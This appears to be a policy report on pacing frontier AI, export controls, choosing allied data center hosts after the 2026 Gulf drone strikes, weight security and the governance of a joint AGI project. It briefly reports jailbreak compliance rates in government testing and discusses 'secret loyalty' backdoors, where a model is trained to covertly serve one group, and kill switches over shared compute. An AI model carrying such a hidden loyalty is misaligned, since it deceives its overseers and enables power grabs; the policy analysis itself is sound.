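Anthropic expects that a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them. It also considers Chinese laboratories less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, tested how models responded to plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around their safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for American models.

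Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Developers would have to spend that time on alignment, the work of making models reliably do what people intend.

Anthropic recently showed that a leading developer can delay training on its own. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to alignment projects. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining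 Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. He also calls six weeks very substantial, because the leading American developers usually stay within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the delay to Anthropic's training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2–3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Each week of delay to the run would therefore postpone them by less than half a day. The effect is small because Anthropic can continue its research in the meantime, with help from its existing models and experiments on the chips reserved for the run.

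The delay still gives Anthropic the full six weeks for the security and alignment work it wants to finish before it starts training one particular model. But delaying a training run is a poor way to slow AI progress as a whole.

Amodei has also proposed a waiting period of 60–90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly better new model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to evaluate the proposal in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The table combines their results with Lifland's.

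| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pre-training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

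Waiting periods work better because they slow the use of AI in AI research, but still fall well short of Amodei's year or two. At the ratio in the last row, delaying superintelligence by a year would require waiting almost six months after every model. The true figure is probably higher, because each day of waiting adds less delay in the 60-day case than in the 14-day case. All these estimates come from one model of AI progress, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large.

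The larger problem is that Anthropic's closest competitors are American. If Anthropic waited six months and OpenAI didn't, OpenAI would move ahead, and the world would gain little time. A national lead over China leaves time for safety work only if the leading American developers slow down together. Amodei therefore proposes that developers in democratic countries agree on limits, and says that some forms of coordination face legal obstacles and need government support.

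So far, being ahead of China has not removed the competitive pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development.

Whether a lead would give the United States enough time for safety work depends on how long that work would take. If it would take a year, a 12-month lead could in principle be enough, though the United States would have to use all of it. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than any lead the United States has. In that case, only an international agreement could provide the time, and the lead would mainly be useful in negotiating one.

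### Are a few large clusters easier to oversee?

A frontier training run can occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months, and a site that large is hard to hide. A government that licensed and inspected a handful of such sites could probably find most of the largest runs on its territory. Trusted host countries would help because inspectors need access to the sites and need courts that will enforce their decisions.

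Inspectors can't easily tell by looking at a building who is using its chips or for what. Developers can link distant sites for a single training run and spread experiments across many small sites. Most of the world's AI compute is outside the largest data centers. Distillation doesn't require a large cluster in an allied country.

American regulators have begun to consider who uses computing power rather than where the chips are located. For years, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, did not count renting out computing power as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this position to a 2009 opinion. The position allowed Chinese companies to train models in Southeast Asia on chips they could not legally import.

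A new rule, in force since November 19, 2026, closes much of that gap. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. An exporter now needs a license to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data center that provides significant compute to companies based in China. The rule also covers other countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a license.

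BIS sets the threshold low, at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed on which an H100 scores about 15,800. About 760 H100s reach it, whereas a final training run at OpenAI might have needed 340,000 at the end of 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centers count as one, so a company can't escape the rule by dividing its chips among them.

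Amodei's preferred form of oversight also works through companies. Independent evaluators would have ongoing, employee-like access to a developer and would examine its training process as well as its finished models. They could follow a run across ten sites as long as one company controlled it, so having few developers matters more for this kind of oversight than having few sites.

Inspectors in allied data centers would learn nothing about training in China, which any agreement to slow down would have to cover. Technology that checks a chip's location might help. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief believes it could reduce smuggling to negligible levels, and says Nvidia has reportedly built such a system. But a chip's location alone would not show what it was computing, and the method wouldn't cover Huawei-made chips.

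### How the main designs differ

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, issued in January 2025, came closest to putting the allied argument into law. It let eighteen favored countries buy advanced chips with few restrictions, capped sales to most others, and kept China and other embargoed countries shut out. The usual cap was about 50,000 H100-equivalents per country through 2027, half the size of the largest single site in September 2024. Approved companies could exceed it, but American ones had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside the favored group. The framework also controlled exports of the weights of certain advanced models.

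The framework never took full effect. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework and would replace it. No full replacement followed until the November 2026 rule, which formally rescinded most of the framework, including the controls on model weights. The rule requires licenses for chips going to several groups of countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that companies will divert chips to China. In those five countries, buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The new system sets no worldwide caps and no minimum share for the United States or its allies.

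The three proposals from outside government would distribute compute differently.

| Design | Where frontier compute would be | What other countries would get |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Framework (2025) | Mostly the United States and 18 favored countries | Capped numbers of chips, and none for embargoed countries |
| CNAS | Under American control | Lesser amounts |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | Across a broad coalition of democracies | Not specified |
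| Anthropic | With American developers | Access to American AI, with tight limits on China |

CNAS is most concerned with who controls the chips, wherever they are located. Under its plan, allies would continue to receive chips but would depend on American decisions about the largest clusters.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, give allies a larger role. They propose that democracies approve one another's investments quickly, plan jointly for inputs such as critical minerals, cooperate on safety research, and share standards for reporting incidents. They want democracies to build faster than their rivals, rather than the whole world to build faster. In their financial model, shorter waits for power do more toward that goal than subsidies.

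Anthropic's proposal starts with constraining the rival. It would stop smuggling and offshore access, tighten controls on chipmaking machines, deter distillation and promote exports of American AI. These steps are meant to produce the 12–24 month lead Anthropic describes, though only the lower end of that range looks plausible.

These designs concentrate compute in certain countries or under American companies. None requires a few giant facilities, and most would allow dozens of sites.

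Controls that reach into third countries also put American sales at risk. Before the November rule, Brookings published a warning that such controls would do little except isolate American companies from the global market. The exemption for American buyers reduces that risk, but a Malaysian or Brazilian company that can't get a license may look for Chinese chips. Huawei can't yet meet demand in China, so it has few to export. If its production grows as planned, the threat to American sales will become more serious toward 2030.

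### China's response and the risk of a race

Chinese companies publicly disagree about how much the controls hurt. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a Huawei executive's claim that Chinese chipmakers have largely overcome them and that Chinese models rival American ones. But DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, and Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying controlled American chips "really huge". Both sides have something to gain, since Huawei sells the domestic alternative and AI developers would like Washington to relax the rules. The production estimates are better evidence, and they support the developers' account.

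Beijing's refusal to allow imports of some American chips is harder to interpret. McGuire thinks it is almost certainly a negotiating tactic to win access to better chips. But Tom's Hardware reports that China is also pushing domestic suppliers to meet up to 80% of demand, and Nvidia's disappearance from the market fits that aim at least as well.

In October 2026, China published its own draft export controls on AI technologies. Both governments therefore want some control over which AI technology leaves their countries.

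The most serious objection to the allied strategy is that it could provoke the race it is meant to win. A government that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to spend more, take more risks and refuse limits on its own developers. Anthropic describes China's leaders as already highly motivated to lead in AI, and argues that talks about safety are most likely to succeed while the United States has a large lead. China's chip programs began before the export controls, so the ambition is not new. But the claim about talks is untested, because the United States has never had a lead that large.

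Lifland would reverse the order and have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

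Export controls could serve either plan. In a negotiation, the United States could offer to relax them in return for limits on training that both sides can verify. That offer would be credible only if Washington were willing to give up some of its lead, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of preserving that lead.

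## Choosing host countries: speed, theft, attack and dependence

If governments decide to keep frontier training among allies, they still have to choose which countries should host it. Companies mostly want to build where they can switch on their chips soonest. Governments also have to consider whether a host can protect a site from thieves and drones, and whether it might use the site as leverage.

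### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare ten countries using a financial model of one hypothetical data center, a 100 MW site filled with Nvidia GB200 chips. The countries are Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. For each country, the model estimates spending on chips, construction, cooling, electricity, staff and taxes, and the revenue from renting out the chips for twelve years. It also includes a value for the business after those twelve years, and it discounts future cash flows by about 6% a year. Revenue per chip is the same in every country, so differences between countries come from costs and timing.

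An American site is worth roughly $10 billion in this model. The table shows how much of that value it would lose under various changes.

| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Moderate tariff on servers | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of Finland's | $60 million |

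A one-year delay reduces the site's value by about 5.5%, more than doubling the electricity price would. The electricity price matters less because electricity takes up less than 5% of revenue in the model, and the chips cost far more.

Most of the cost of delay comes from the discount rate. At a 6% annual rate, starting a $10 billion project a year late reduces its value to $10 billion ÷ 1.06, a loss of about $570 million, if nothing else changes. A frontier developer probably loses more than 5.5%, because this calculation leaves out the advantage its rivals gain during the delay.

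### How delay and war reorder the ranking

Time to power, the time from approval of a data center to running chips, averages about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Connecting to the grid is the biggest problem for most operators. The UAE's government can tell its state-owned utilities to put AI first. Many American developers avoid the queue by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines. The 24-month American figure is the average of 18 months for sites that start this way and 30 months for sites that wait for the grid.

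Phillips-Robins and colleagues have only moderate-to-low confidence in the timelines outside the United States. The UAE estimate rests largely on one unfinished project, Stargate UAE. The two-month gap between the two fastest countries therefore means little, but the gap of about 18 months between the United States and Germany is probably real.

Modest changes in these timelines reorder the ranking:

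| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Default, without the war in Iran | UAE first, 3.5% ahead of the United States in second place |
| American projects nine months faster | United States first |
| American projects a year slower | United States fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India |
| Indian projects a year faster | India rises from fifth to second |
| UAE projects 18 months slower, costs unchanged | UAE fourth |
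| Short Gulf war: six-month delay, 10% higher non-IT construction costs, war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending a year | UAE 1.7% behind the United States |
| Long Gulf war: one-year delay, 20% higher non-IT construction costs, war insurance at 1% a year | UAE sixth, 7.8% behind the United States |

Demand matters more than any of these factors. In the model, 5% more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5%, more than twice the UAE's advantage over the United States.

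The model assumes a 100 MW data center, which has about a tenth of the power of New Carlisle, the largest frontier training site in November 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the finances of a 1 GW site to look similar, because most costs grow in line with the number of chips. The timelines are harder to extend to that scale. New Carlisle, in Indiana, had nearly 500 MW running within 18 months, while the developers of a planned 720 MW site in Northumberland, England, expect to start operating in 2030 and finish in 2036. The ranking is therefore a much better guide to where companies will want ordinary large data centers than to where an alliance could put a gigawatt of training capacity.

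### Four risks of hosting abroad

A company choosing a site doesn't bear all the harm from a bad choice. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), part of a project funded by Google's charitable arm, identifies four risks to national security that commercial calculations leave out.

Spies, criminals or insiders could steal model weights, sabotage equipment, or gain hidden access to watch or manipulate the models. A host government may also have the legal power to make a company hand over data or change how it operates. Even close allies' intelligence and data laws don't always match American interests.

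Dependence builds more slowly. Data centers are expensive to move, so a host with a large share of American compute could use it as leverage in a dispute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this leverage to that of oil exporters. They think a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could do real harm by threatening to take that compute offline. The last risk is physical attack, which a host can't rule out by signing an agreement.

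Only foreign jurisdiction and dependence on a host country are specific to sites abroad. Theft and attack are also risks for a data center in Texas, although their likelihood varies by location.

Brookings argues that the United States should decide which kinds of work can go to which countries, instead of accepting or rejecting foreign sites altogether. Training models at home and running them abroad, close to their users, would reduce dependence, because a developer can move inference to another site more easily than it can rebuild a training cluster. It would do much less to prevent theft, because any site that runs a model needs a copy of its weights, which are what a thief most wants. Older models, whose weights are worth less, and experiments on small models would be safer to run abroad.

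### The strikes of March 2026

On March 1, 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the UAE that belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud provider. A third drone landed near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it. According to Iranian state media, the Revolutionary Guard chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work.

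*Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water used to fight the fires caused more damage. The physical damage disrupted services that businesses, financial institutions and government bodies relied on, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). The disruption stayed local, unlike earlier AWS software failures that had spread around the world. AWS told customers to move their work to other regions and warned of a long recovery.

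AWS usually protects customers against the loss of a building by dividing each region into at least three zones, with separate data centers that can take over from one another. The zones are far enough apart to protect against a fire or a power cut, but they are all within 100 km of each other, so a war could damage several at once.

The damage was worse than first reported. On September 15, AWS said it could not restore several sites in Bahrain or one in the UAE, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Most customers in the UAE had already restarted elsewhere from backups or data they could still copy. In Bahrain, customers permanently lost whatever they had not moved before the region went down. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that AWS is replacing the equipment but has given no date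 for reopening.

Insurance became much more expensive and harder to get. In *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026), an executive at the insurance broker Aon says that $100 million of cover against war and terrorism cost $250,000 a year before the conflict and $5 million by April. The most cover a developer could buy for a single property fell from $3 billion to about $100 million. That would insure about 0.5% of the value of a $20 billion data center, down from 15%.

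Given these prices, the long-war scenario looks optimistic about the UAE's position, because it assumes a premium of 1% of capital spending a year. At the April rate, full cover would have cost 5% a year, and nobody was selling it. If prices stay near that level, owners will have to bear most of the risk themselves.

Amazon's buildings served ordinary cloud customers, so the strikes show only part of what losing a frontier training site would mean. A developer can keep copies of its weights in other countries, as AWS customers did with their data, but it can't back up its chips or power supply. Even in the fastest countries, a new site takes about two years to build.

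### Why theft and attack call for different layouts

More sites make it less likely that an attacker destroys everything, but they also give thieves more places to try. The following calculation is an original illustration with made-up probabilities. Suppose that each site has a 5% chance each year of being destroyed, and a separate 5% chance of a breach in which someone steals the weights stored there. Suppose also that every site holds the weights and that what happens at one site doesn't affect the others. With n sites, the yearly chances are

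all sites destroyed = 0.05^n

weights stolen at least once = 1 − 0.95^n

| Sites | All compute destroyed | Average share of compute destroyed | Weights stolen at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | practically zero | 5% | 40% |

Five sites are almost never all lost in the same year, but the annual chance of at least one theft rises from 5% for one site to about 23% for five. Over five years, it reaches 72%, compared with 23% for a single site. Dispersal therefore protects against attack but increases the risk of theft, because an attacker has to destroy every site to stop all the work, while a thief needs only one copy.

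Dispersal leaves the average loss from attacks at 5% of the compute each year, but it replaces a small chance of losing all the compute with a larger chance of losing part of it.

A 5% annual chance of destruction is far too high an estimate for most countries. It was not absurd for the Gulf in the spring of 2026, since an insurer that charges 5% of the insured sum each year breaks even if it pays out the full sum once every twenty years.

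The weakest part of the example is its assumption that sites are independent, because one war can hit several sites in a region at once, as it did in March. If a war that destroys every site in the region has a 2% chance of happening each year, the yearly chance of losing them all is at least 2%, no matter how many sites there are. Dispersal protects against attack only if the sites are far enough apart to face different enemies. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* makes a similar point about AWS's backup zones.

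Shared weaknesses have the opposite effect on theft. If all five sites run the same software and one flaw opens all of them, the chance of at least one theft stays close to 5%, because the other four copies give a thief little extra chance of success. So five sites in one region with identical security are only a little safer from war than one site, and only a little more exposed to theft.

Better security can offset the extra exposure, but to bring the combined yearly risk of theft at five sites back down to 5%, a developer would have to cut the risk at each site from 5% to about 1%. It could also store the newest weights at only two of the five sites and use the others for experiments or older models. That would lower the combined risk to about 10%, even if the risk at each site stayed at 5%. Splitting a training run across sites makes it harder to limit where the newest weights are stored,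 because each site normally holds a full copy.

Whether theft or attack is the greater danger depends on what the lead consists of. A thief gets a model that rivals would probably have matched within months, and the owner keeps the chips to train a better one. A strike on a large share of a country's compute removes its means of training for much longer. If the American advantage lies mainly in compute, as Parrack argues, losing the chips would be worse than losing one model. But theft can go unnoticed, and a stolen model with strong hacking skills could do great harm in the months before rivals would have matched it.

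### Security standards for sites that hold weights

In 2024, researchers at RAND proposed a scale of five security levels for model weights, each defined by the kind of attacker that it should stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. The routine operations of leading state hacking groups.
5. The top-priority operations of the most capable states.

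An alliance that worries about China stealing frontier weights would need level 4 or 5. The RAND researchers' advice includes keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, letting fewer people access them, and hiring outside experts to try to break in. The advice on copies rests on the same logic as the calculation above, but it is hard to follow for a model that serves customers from dozens of data centers.

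Cybersecurity doesn't protect data centers from drone attacks. Brookings lists reinforced buildings, underground sites, jamming equipment and air defenses as possible protection, but warns that they are costly and may fail against a sustained swarm of cheap drones. They may also leave the power supply exposed. The UAE is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

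Governments could make such standards a condition for buying chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest an export system, perhaps negotiated with allies, that favors coalition members and gives them a reason to keep shared rules on data center security.

### The Gulf

The Gulf states offer speed and money, but all four risks are high there. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced AI partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. According to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), the UAE would build a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, and the United States would allow imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Saudi deal consisted of agreements between companies, with more than $80 billion of investment across both countries. Two months later, the governments were still working out the details and the security measures.

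By December 8, 2026, the developer of the UAE campus had finished two buildings that will provide the first 200 MW, or 4% of the planned total (Nagraj, *UAE–US AI Campus*, 2026). Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that testing of the site has begun and preparations for the next phase are under way. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026).

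It is less clear who will use it. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant and planned to take 20% of the capacity. In September, *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (*Wall Street Journal*, 2026) reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease and that the deal appeared to have stalled. Iran has publicly threatened OpenAI's planned site there.

OpenAI has nevertheless strengthened its other ties to Abu Dhabi. It has signed agreements there on energy, investment and public services, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). Funds in the region are also reportedly in talks to join a $20–30 billion financing round. Their investment could make OpenAI dependent on Gulf capital even if it never trains a model in the Gulf.

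The UAE's government can connect a data center quickly because it controls utilities, and that control would also let it cut one off. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that Gulf governments have close ties to China and want AI for surveillance. They favor working with Gulf countries without relying on them heavily.

Egan recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, and supplying less powerful compute to other partners. That seems right for the Gulf. A data center in Abu Dhabi that runs older models for customers in the region would put few secrets at risk, and a strike on it would not halt the training of new models.

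### European and Asian allies

America's closest allies offer more security than the Gulf, but building there takes longer. Egan singles out Australia and the United Kingdom, America's partners in the AUKUS defense pact, as trusted hosts for frontier AI. They could help the United States get around bottlenecks at home and keep benefiting from returns to scale. But projects in Britain take about ten months longer than in America, and industrial electricity costs about three times as much. Australia would have to start almost from scratch.

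The European Union plans up to five "Gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each, roughly as many as OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, had at the end of 2025. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 nonbinding expressions of interest from potential builders, but nobody had started construction a year later.

Some European countries could do better. Finland ranks close behind the United States in the financial model because it has a cool climate, cheap power and permitting steps that run in parallel. France has approved land for data centers at twelve sites in advance and has found four more next to power stations, where a grid connection could be almost immediate. French and Emirati investors are planning a data center venture of more than $30 billion, so a site in France may still depend partly on Gulf money.

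South Korea has the second-longest timeline of the ten countries, and more than half of its recent power-grid upgrades have run late. Cloud companies charge about 23% more to rent AI chips there, which could make up for some of the delay. But South Korea is within range of North Korean missiles, so a cluster there would share some of the Gulf's exposure to attack. A site in Finland or Australia would add more protection to a network based in the United States, because a war in one region would be less likely to reach the others.

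### Building only in the United States

Building at home avoids foreign jurisdiction and dependence on a host country. American sites are also far from most wars, but hackers and insiders remain a threat.

The main obstacle is local opposition. Some counties have banned new data centers, and some states are moving toward bans. Days after the November 2026 midterm elections, OpenAI promised to change how it builds its sites, as Combs reports in *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake* (2026). Developers can still go where they are welcome, and Haranas notes that Amazon has announced about $18 billion of data center investment in Louisiana in 2026 alone. But if opposition delayed the typical American project by a year, the United States would fall to fifth in the ranking.

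Power is the other limit. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that AI data centers worldwide will probably use more than 100 GW by 2030. The American grid has about 1,250 GW of generating capacity but grew slowly for two decades. This supports their claim that the United States can't build all of the world's AI infrastructure.

Frontier training needs much less than that. Epoch AI's hypothetical 10 GW training run would fit beside existing gas plants in the eastern United States, and final training runs use a small share of a developer's annual compute. The United States could therefore probably keep frontier training at home for several years, even if much of the inference moved abroad. Allied sites would provide extra capacity and protection against delays at home, but they would also add places from which someone could steal the weights.

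## Who would control allied training, and on what terms

After choosing host countries, an alliance would still have to decide who controls the models. If the leading American developers merged, one organization would have more power over AI than any company has today. The alliance would also have to decide whether its smaller members get votes, copies of the weights, or only a promise of service. Most writers on these questions are thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

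### One Western project or several

Merging Western AGI projects into one would leave it without a Western competitor, which should make it easier to delay a release for safety testing. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue that this benefit may be small, because teams inside one project can race too, and regulation could restrain separate companies. They add that competition can improve safety, for example when companies examine one another's models or publish safety research to look more responsible.

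Pooled compute could lengthen the American lead over China and leave more time to pause. But China might merge its own developers in response, or try to slow the United States, for instance by blockading Taiwan. And if Washington had justified the merger as a way to beat China, stopping to use the lead for safety work would be politically harder.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had less than a third of the combined compute of the five leading American developers, so a merger would give the top project a bit more than three times as much. If the frontier's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, that increase would add roughly five months to the lead. A merger that delayed work by five months would cancel the gain. Slower discovery would reduce it gradually. If methods improved twofold a year instead of 2.8-fold because fewer teams were trying different ideas, the gain would be gone in a little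 over three years.

Some critics expect a single project to be much slower than that and see the delay as an advantage because it would leave more time for safety work. They cite nuclear fusion, where governments put most of their money into one reactor design for decades. But fusion may have become centralized because it was so difficult, and a slow American project leaves more time for safety work only if China is slow as well.

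A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection, but it would also attract stronger and earlier attacks. Hadshar and Davidson think the government could secure several companies if it wanted to. Critics answer that a thief needs to get into only the weakest one. At the odds used earlier for five sites, five projects face a 23% chance of at least one theft each year, and a single project faces a 5% chance. A merger therefore reduces the risk of theft unless it makes a successful attack on the remaining project more than 4.5 times as likely. It would probably reduce the risk from criminal groups, which can't easily become much better at hacking just because a target is more valuable, but China could put far more effort into a single target. Hadshar and Davidson likewise expect a merger to do more to keep weights from weaker groups than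 from China.

A related argument for fewer projects compares building a powerful AI system to drawing a ball from an urn in which a few balls are catastrophic. If each system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, five projects that build one each have a 9.6% chance of at least one disaster. However, the risk depends on the number of systems rather than the number of projects. A single project that built five systems in a row would face the same 9.6% chance, unless it learned from each one or took more care.

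Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentration of power. Competing companies have a reason to sell their best models widely and cheaply, but a single project could keep its best models to itself. Fewer outside experts would also be able to detect wrongdoing, such as training a model to covertly serve one person or group (a "secret loyalty"). A few people with sole access to the strongest models and close ties to the government would be in a good position to attempt a coup.

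They find it very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They would reconsider if only one project could be made secure, or if regulation could not restrain several. They put the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do. Someone who thinks AI itself is likely to seize control has more reason to accept the political risks of a merger.

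Some of the benefits don't require a merger. Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leading developer sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, the rule would limit the developer's lead over other Western developers to about ten and a half months. Most leads today are shorter than that, so the rule would matter only if one developer pulled far ahead.

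### Three designs for a joint project

Several writers have tried to design a joint project that would avoid the worst of these dangers. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models its proposal on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Taiwan would not be a founder, because its absence might make China more willing to join later. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt.

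In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading companies. It would be modeled on the F-35 fighter program, in which allies share the cost and receive technology and aircraft according to their contributions. The project would start with one pilot training run and grow if that succeeded. Companies could still train frontier models privately, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the project first, and eventually perhaps exclusively, with companies getting them a generation later.

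Forethought mentions a narrower design as a way to limit a central project's power. The project could do only pre-training and safety testing, and it would have to share access to models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers.

| Design | Who decides | Where the compute is | Who can use the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | The United States on most matters; two-thirds majorities on major ones | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | Members, and other countries in good standing through paid access |
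| Belfield's partnership | The US government, after consulting allies | The United States | Allies, through a central service or licensed local operators |
| Shared pre-training project | Not specified | Not specified | Competing companies and their customers |

### Could the allies restrain the United States?

The Intelsat plan is meant to give other countries influence over a few important decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), this makes the plan more acceptable to Washington and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and other governments, companies and individuals could buy the last 23% in stages. Countries would vote in proportion to their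 equity, and other shareholders would have no vote.

Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions would include the choice of developer, the goals and limits built into the AI, the release of weights and changes to the treaty itself. The founders' consent is essential because the vote threshold alone may not restrain the United States at all. Before anyone buys any of the last 23%, the United States would have 52 of the 77 existing votes, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. It would have the same share if companies bought the entire 23% and non-voting shares didn't count.

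With the second condition, the United States would need at least five of the other eight founders to agree. But the draft treaty attached to the plan, which also appears in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, leaves that condition out. Without it, the United States might be able to rewrite the treaty alone. The omission is probably an oversight in a rough draft, but it shows how much the allies' protection depends on one clause.

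The plan also has physical safeguards. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to cooperate to decrypt them. This protects stored copies, but a model has to be decrypted to run, so the United States could try to seize a working copy in an American data center. To guard against this, the leaders of all founding countries would have access to kill switches for the project's data centers. If any one of them could use the switches alone, a hacker who broke into the least secure government's system could stop the whole project. Forethought concedes that the United States might refuse this arrangement, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own.

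In Belfield's version, allies would have much weaker rights. He expects them to be consulted but to have no vote, because the United States wouldn't risk being outvoted. Their main protection would be the ability to leave, which is a weak threat once an ally has paid for chips that sit in the United States. A country that supplies essential chipmaking machines could still withhold future deliveries. Belfield himself recalls that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and that the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.

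Belfield nevertheless ranks an allied project ahead of both a private and a purely American one on five of seven criteria, including safety and resistance to misuse. The allied project comes second on security and last on feasibility. On misuse, Belfield argues that a president would find it hard to plan a surprise attack in secret if allies and companies had to know about each large training run. This is plausible for training, but a finished model is easier to misuse in secret because the government running it wouldn't need its allies' help.

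Both plans leave the final balance of power open. The draft treaty would be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. Intelsat also began with interim terms. Its members started negotiating permanent terms in 1969, and these took effect in 1973, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. Unlike satellites, AGI could make American engineers, soldiers and factories vastly more productive during the interim period, so the smaller members might have much less to bargain with when it ended.

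### Could anyone restrain the project's own leaders?

The people who ran the project might dominate even if no single country did. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how this could happen. By default, the project's board would have the final say over what the AI will and won't do. If AI improved itself very quickly, the project could become so much stronger than everyone else that its board would in effect be a world government. A private company would be less likely to get that far, because its own government could step in first.

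The note therefore favors a project run by several democracies. If one government turned authoritarian, the others would oppose it. Voting shares would be fixed, because a country could otherwise gain votes by creating large numbers of digital citizens.

Votes can't reveal a secret loyalty in a model, however. The board would depend on the company that trained the model to tell it what was in the training data and how the model behaved. Under both the Intelsat plan and Belfield's partnership, independent experts would need access to the training process, and a monopoly would leave fewer experts outside the project. Belfield also proposes strong protection for whistleblowers and oversight by Congress and the courts. These would help only if the overseers could understand the evidence they were given.

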